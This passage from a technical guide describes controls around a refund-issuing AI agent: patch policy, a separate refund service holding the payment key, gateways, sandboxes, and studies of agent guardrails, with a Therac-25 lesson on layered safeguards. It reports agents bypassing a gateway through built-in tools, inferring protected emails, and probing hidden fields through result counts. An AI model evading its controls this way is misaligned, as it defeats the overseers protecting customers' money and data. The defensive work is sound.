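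An exposed gateway may never be attacked, so the shop should compare the risk of waiting with the risk of installing a new release. Suppose, using invented figures, that one new release in 10,000 is malicious, an attacker has a 2% chance of breaking into a reachable gateway while the shop waits, and either event costs $100,000. Delaying a fix to that gateway would then add an average of $2,000 in expected losses and avoid at most $10. Delaying a routine release with no security fix would also avoid up to $10, but would add almost no security risk. The true figures are uncertain, but delaying the gateway fix would still be the worse choice even if malicious releases were 100 times as common.

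### A rule for routine and urgent updates

The shop can therefore wait seven days by default and make an exception when three things are true:

1. The flaw is in a version the shop runs.
2. An attacker could reach it.
3. The shop can't quickly close it in another way, such as by turning off a feature or blocking an address.

If nobody can settle the second point within a few hours, the shop should assume the answer is yes. Agents make this easy to misjudge. Data that a user controlled could trigger the LangChain Core flaw, so a customer's message might reach code on a server that no outsider can contact directly. The shop also shouldn't wait for a CISA listing before installing a fix, though a listing for a component it runs is a good reason to reconsider a flaw it had put off fixing. CISA treats some listed flaws as much more urgent than others. thrunt's *BerriAI LiteLLM SQL Injection Vulnerability*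 (2026) records a deadline for federal agencies three days after the listing for CVE-2026-42208, while agencies had 14 days for CVE-2026-59822.

The exception to the waiting period should cover only the flawed package, in the exact version that the advisory names. Updating every package to its newest version would also bring in releases that are only a few hours old. PyPI reports that Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. This is useful as long as the tool only proposes the update and the update goes live only after it passes the shop's tests.

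An urgent fix can skip the wait, but it still has to pass these tests:

- **Origin.** The file has a valid signature or attestation if the project provides one, and a source other than the project's own pages confirms the version. In March, attackers appeared to control the owner's account.
- **Other changes.** The new lock file differs from the old one only in the fixed package and anything that package strictly needs.
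- **Claim A.** A $201 refund pauses on every route, and a $199 refund goes through.
- **Claim B.** The system blocks the canary address in chat, in streamed replies and in email, and lets the test customer's own address through.
- **Saved runs.** A refund that was awaiting approval on the old version resumes correctly on the new one. The LangChain Core fix changed how saved objects load, so this is a likely place for trouble.
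- **Monitoring.** A deliberate block appears on the dashboard. A shop that moves from LiteLLM 1.84 to 1.88.6 for a security fix, for example, also gets the changed error code for blocked requests.
- **The repair itself.** Every server reports the new version, and the protection that had lapsed works again. After the fix for CVE-2026-59822, for example, the gateway must refuse a request with an invalid key.

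All of these can run automatically with a fake model, so a team that has prepared them could finish well within 24 hours, ahead of the 36 hours that Sysdig measured. The team can postpone the large comparison of detection rates, but until that is done, it shouldn't quote the old version's catch rate as evidence for claim B.

Sometimes the fix fails a test. Suppose the new version closes the hole that lets strangers into the gateway but no longer pauses large refunds, so the agent could pay $340 without asking. The shop can install the fix, disable `issue_refund`, and have staff pay refunds by hand until the maintainers or the shop's own developers repair the approval step. Customers will wait longer, but both safety claims will remain true in the meantime.

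Installing a fix also doesn't recover anything that attackers have already taken. LiteLLM told everyone who had run the malicious versions to replace every password and key on the affected machines. For CVE-2026-42208, Dholakia and Jaffer advised users whose gateway had been reachable from an untrusted network to search its database history for signs of an attack. If the shop updates its gateway but keeps the same payment key, a thief who copied the key before the update can still use it to issue refunds months later.

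## Enforcing the rule outside the framework

No guardrail in the framework can stop the nightly script, or a thief with the shop's payment key, from issuing refunds. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that even the agent's own code could in principle bypass a guardrail imported as a library, because both run in the same process. The shop can avoid these problems by also enforcing its rules outside the framework.

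### Five places for an outside control

The table begins with a separate service and ends with the machine on which the framework runs.

| Control | What it can examine | What it can stop | Main cost | Framework changes it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the refund service | Amount, order, earlier refunds | Any refund that goes through the service | The shop has to build and run the service | All, even a move to another framework |
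| Narrow credentials | Which key is in use, and for what operation | Operations the key doesn't permit | More keys to issue and replace | All, if the new version gets the same key |
| Gateway | Tool name, arguments, often the user | Calls routed through it | Another service, with a description of every tool | Those that leave the route and format of calls alone |
| Operating-system sandbox | Files, programs, network addresses | Access beyond the permitted set | Set-up work, and some legitimate tools may fail | All, if the shop starts the sandbox itself |
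| Kernel-level control | Requests to open files, start programs or connect | The kinds of request it monitors | Administrator rights and a compatible kernel | All, though a kernel update may break it |

A credential is a key or token that lets a program use a service, and it often permits more than the job needs. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to summarise one project but holds a key to many. The shop can give its agent a key that lets it read orders and request refunds, while only the refund service holds the key that moves money. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a stricter design that issues a short-lived key for each approved action. The key expires when the action is complete, so a thief who copies it afterwards can't use it.

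A gateway can apply detailed rules, but only to the calls that reach it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tested one with two agent frameworks whose built-in command-line, file and web tools were still on. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools and never contacted the gateway. A framework update that turned on such a tool by default could have the same effect. Kodathala gives three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

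- a program that searches the configuration for overlapping tools
- a network whose only exit is the gateway
- keeping all secrets on the gateway, so that a tool that avoids it has no key to use

Restricting the network is one use of a sandbox. The shop should start the sandbox itself and run the whole agent inside it, because CrewAI's former code tool showed the risk of letting the framework choose the sandbox. A kernel-level control also covers code that the framework doesn't track. But Toyoda and colleagues found that it can't read a refund's amount and may not load on a given kernel version.

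### Moving the $200 limit into the refund service

For claim A, the shop writes a small refund service and makes it the only holder of the payment key. The $340 refund for the coffee machine then goes as follows:

1. **Request.** The agent calls `issue_refund`, which now only passes the order number and amount to the refund service.
2. **Check.** The service adds the amount to any earlier refunds on the order, which it reads from the payment company's ledger. The total is above $200 and there is no approval record, so the service stores the request, pays nothing and answers "pending".
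3. **Review.** A manager signs in to a separate page, using an account that the agent can't reach, and reads the stored request.
4. **Approval.** The page writes a record containing the order, the amount, the account to be paid, the manager's name and an expiry time. The agent's key doesn't permit writing to the place where these records are kept.
5. **Payment.** The service confirms that the record matches the request and is neither expired nor used. It reads the ledger again, marks the record as used and pays.

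Including the amount in the approval prevents its use for a larger refund. Checking the ledger again catches any refund that a colleague has paid by hand in the meantime. Without the "used" mark, a retry after a network error could pay the customer twice. The service must also handle requests for the same order one at a time. Otherwise, if two $170 requests arrive together, it could check the ledger for both before either refund appears there.

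Redpanda, a data company where Millstone and colleagues work, has a production system that similarly ties each approval to one stored request. Millstone and colleagues' published prototype can hold a request but not resume it, so they didn't test the full approval process.

An approval record also protects against a customer who falsely writes "the manager has already approved this". The agent may believe the claim, but the service still requires a record, which only the review page can create. Kodathala applies the same principle to the identity of the person giving instructions, which the gateway takes from a cryptographic signature on each message, never from the text.

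The change closes most of the gaps on the shop's coverage map. The nightly script no longer has a payment key, so it has to send its $500 refund to the service, which holds the refund. `refund_order` and `close_complaint` no longer have a key either, so their refunds also go to the service. The payment company's own hosted refund tool still bypasses the service, unless the shop connects to it with a key that can't issue refunds.

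Framework faults now do less harm. If an update drops the approval pause, the agent requests $340, receives "pending", and may wrongly tell the customer the money is on its way, but the shop hasn't paid. If an update moves the amount from `amount` to `payment.amount`, the service rejects every request because the amount is missing. Customers will complain within hours, and the shop will find the fault.

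The service still can't check whether a refund is deserved. Fifty refunds of $199 on fifty orders would all go through, so the shop might add a limit on the daily total. The service also can't make managers read requests carefully. Millstone and colleagues warn that tired approvers may start to approve everything, and advise companies to review the policy when the number of requests rises.

### Why claim B is harder to move

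The refund service can check claim A using an order number, an amount and a ledger. Checking claim B requires the whole reply and the customer's record, and even those may not show whose data a detail is. For example, "14 Mill Lane" could be a stranger's address or the address of the shop's returns depot.

The shop could run its detector in the service that delivers chat messages, which has the text and the customer's identity. The check would then keep working after a framework update and cover replies from other programs too. But the detector would still miss the same cases and have to hold back streamed text. If it also needed a list of the records the agent had read, the framework would have to supply it.

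Restricting what the agent can read is more promising, because an agent can't copy another customer's address into a reply if it never receives that address. The shop's order service can take the customer's identity from the login session instead of the tool call, and return only that customer's orders.

Millstone and colleagues tested this idea with simulated Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work. They placed a boundary between the agent and each system to check requests and remove protected records and fields from the responses. They ran four models with and without the boundary, and the prompts included data-handling rules in both cases. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change took effect. The boundary reduced the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%.

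Claim B concerns only what appears in the answer, where the improvement was smaller. Exact protected values appeared in 3.7% of answers without the boundary and 0.2% with it. In most of the failures without the boundary, the model had received protected data but hadn't repeated it.

The boundary also left some gaps. In four of 1,065 trials with the boundary in place, the model worked out a protected email address it had never received, using a person's name and the company's usual address format, and gave the exact address in its answer. In another trial, an agent searched a hidden email field for fragments of text and learned about its contents from the number of results. Millstone and colleagues accept that their boundary can't control the agent's final wording.

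The boundary also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed from 79.1% to 60.9%, according to the study's main judge, a language model. Some of that fall was intended, since the test included tasks that the boundary was supposed to refuse or hold. But even on tasks that the policy allowed in a restricted form, agents completed only 71.7%.

The shop can therefore split claim B in two. The first claim is that the agent has no access to other customers' records, which the shop can enforce in the order service. The second is that the shop's detector blocks a measured share of violating replies.

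### The case for checks inside the framework

Some useful rules need information that only the framework has. Suppose a customer asks to exchange a kettle and the agent requests a $150 refund instead. The refund service finds a valid order and an amount below the limit, so it pays. A check in the framework could compare the refund with the conversation and detect that the customer hadn't asked for one.

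*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A condition can refer to the user's request, the steps so far and the action the agent plans to take next. The response can be to stop the run, ask a person, carry out a fixed alternative or have the model reconsider. An outside service, by contrast, can usually only hold or refuse a request. Checking a condition took one to three milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

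The three researchers wrote rules by hand for agents in three fields.

| Agent | Test | Result with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Code-writing agent | 750 risky instructions in 25 categories | The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run |
| Robot agent | Ten categories of household hazard | The agent completed no hazardous tasks; completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
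| Self-driving car software | Eight law-breaking scenarios | The car obeyed the law in every run |

Wang and colleagues report that the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions. Their counts give 79%, or 91% without two categories in which they found that the agent hadn't written the risky code. They also judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. They based the rules on the test sets' descriptions of the risks, so the results show that the language can express such rules, but not how well a company would anticipate its own risks. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code and prevented law-breaking in five of the eight driving scenarios. One of o1's household rules banned all pouring, which would also stop the agent from watering a plant.

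The tests of AgentSpec didn't include a framework change. Wang and colleagues built it on LangChain 0.3.13 by intercepting the function that runs each step of the loop. They explain how a developer could attach it to AutoGen, but don't report testing it there. LangChain's loop now runs on LangGraph, so a team that upgraded would have to attach the rules to a different function. Rules left attached to a function that no longer ran would stay in the code without checking anything.

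A check inside the framework doesn't have to fail open, though. Yang wrote 13 tests for AgentTrust to confirm that an internal error, such as losing contact with the model that judges difficult cases, sends the action to a person for review.

### The case for separation

He and Yu argue that a model should only propose actions, and that a separate control system should have the power to carry them out. The model states an action, a target and a reason, such as "shut down this server because it has run out of memory". It sees only a temporary label for the server, not its real name. The control system compares the proposal with company policy and the actual state of the servers. It then checks the reason against measurements, so a proposal that cites heavy processor use is rejected if the processor is at 15%. If any step fails, the system refuses the action.

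Checking the agent's reasons partly answers the argument about context, because an outside control can require the agent to send some context with each request. The shop's refund service could ask for a reason and refuse "arrived broken" if the courier hasn't delivered the parcel yet. But the model supplies the reason, so the service can only catch reasons that conflict with a record it can check.

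He and Yu tested their prototype, OpenKedge, on 10,000 simulated cloud operations, of which 2,500 were unsafe. The policy check stopped 2,325 of those and the check on reasons stopped the other 175, so no unsafe operation took effect. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds. He and Yu built the prototype and assembled the test cases themselves, and a perfect score on simulated cases is weak evidence about how the system would handle requests that nobody anticipated. Their guarantee also depends on the control system being the only holder of credentials that can change anything, so a single forgotten key, like the nightly script's, would break it.

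Speed gives little reason to choose one design over the other, because model calls took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds in Kodathala's experiments and a delay of three or even 12 milliseconds hardly matters by comparison. Checks in the framework have more context, but a framework update can't alter checks that run in a separate service. That protection follows from the design, but He and Yu didn't test it, and neither did Kodathala or Millstone and colleagues. Kodathala's gateway blocked every dangerous call that 15 different models attempted, but the framework version stayed the same throughout that experiment.

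The shop can run the missing test itself. On a test server, it removes the approval middleware and requests a $340 refund through every route. The refund service should hold each request. The shop then installs the new framework version and repeats the test.

A system can also enforce the same rule in two places. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on Kubernetes (a system that runs and manages containers), deliberately enforces some rules both at a gateway and in Kubernetes itself. The gateway can block an action earlier and with more context, while the Kubernetes check can't be bypassed.

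### The interlocks missing from the Therac-25

Two layers can also hide each other's faults, as happened with the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces part of the problem to a decision by the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent unsafe operation. In the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for this protection and didn't duplicate all the hardware safeguards.

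The Therac-20 contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner link to the deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. The Therac-20's interlocks had prevented injuries, so nobody recognised the error until after the Therac-25 accidents. Years of safe use had shown that the whole machine was safe, but not that its software was. AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software faults, and it gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹, without justification, that the computer would select the wrong energy.

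A later inspection of the software controlling two critical functions found no faulty paths. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the inspectors couldn't be confident in this result because the code was too complex and they had too little time, so those functions received interlocks that didn't depend on the computer.

The shop could repeat AECL's mistake. Suppose it uses both the framework's approval pause and the refund service's limit for two years without a bad refund. A developer then removes the limit because it seems to duplicate the pause. But the clean record doesn't show that the pause works, since the service would have held any large refund that the pause missed.

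To find such faults early, the shop can send refunds that pause in the framework to the same review page, so that the approval record exists before the request reaches the service. If a request above $200 arrives without a record, the pause has failed and somebody should investigate, even though the shop has lost no money. Leveson and Turner also advise engineers to record the reasons for design decisions, so that nobody undoes them by accident. A comment beside the $200 limit could explain that it must stay even if the framework has its own limit.

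### When the outside control fails too

Most controls outside the framework have a version number and a settings file, unlike a mechanical interlock. Moving a rule to a gateway may therefore just make it depend on a different supplier's code, and the flaws in LiteLLM show that a gateway can give attackers a way in. Kodathala acknowledges that an attacker who fully controls the gateway's host defeats the whole design.

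How serious this is depends on the control. The refund rule can be a page of the shop's own code that rarely changes and is short enough to test on every path. A gateway is much larger and needs an accurate description of each tool. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers came with a description of their result format. Somebody has to write the missing descriptions and update them when a tool changes. Their own experiment had a related fault, in which one simulated system mishandled combined search conditions and applied a broader filter than the policy required in 65 trials. This barely changed the overall results, but in a live system it could return records that the policy excludes. An outside control therefore belongs in the shop's inventory, with its own pinned versions and canary tests.

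A second layer helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose that at any given moment the framework's pause has a 2% chance of being broken and the refund service's limit has a 1% chance. If the causes are unrelated, both are broken 0.02% of the time. Now add a shared cause that disables both with probability *c*:

P(both fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.02 × 0.01

If *c* is 0.5%, the result is about 0.52%, or 26 times as high. The figures are invented, but they show that removing a shared cause can matter more than improving either layer.

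| Shared part | How both layers fail | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Settings file | Someone types 2000 instead of 200 | Keep the service's limit in a separate place |
| Code that reads amounts | Both read "1.340" as $1.34 instead of $1,340 | Have the service accept only whole numbers of cents |
| Policy server | It goes down and both let refunds through | Make the service hold refunds when it gets no answer |
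| Administrator's account | A thief with one password changes both | Use separate accounts, held by different people |
| Detector | Both miss the same kind of address | Restrict what the agent can read |

Settings maintained separately can become inconsistent. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes three teams that maintain rules for a gateway, a framework and a set of tools. When the company changes a threshold, the change reaches only two of them. The paper proposes generating all three sets of rules from one source file. That keeps the rules consistent, but a typo in the file would reach every layer. The shop could generate its everyday settings this way and keep the $200 limit in the refund service as a separate value that only a second person can change.

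On a test server, the shop can stop each component that both layers use, such as the policy server, and confirm that no refund goes out while that component is down. This can reveal shared causes of failure that nobody has listed. The shop should also switch off the refund service's limit on the test server and confirm that the framework's pause works on its own.
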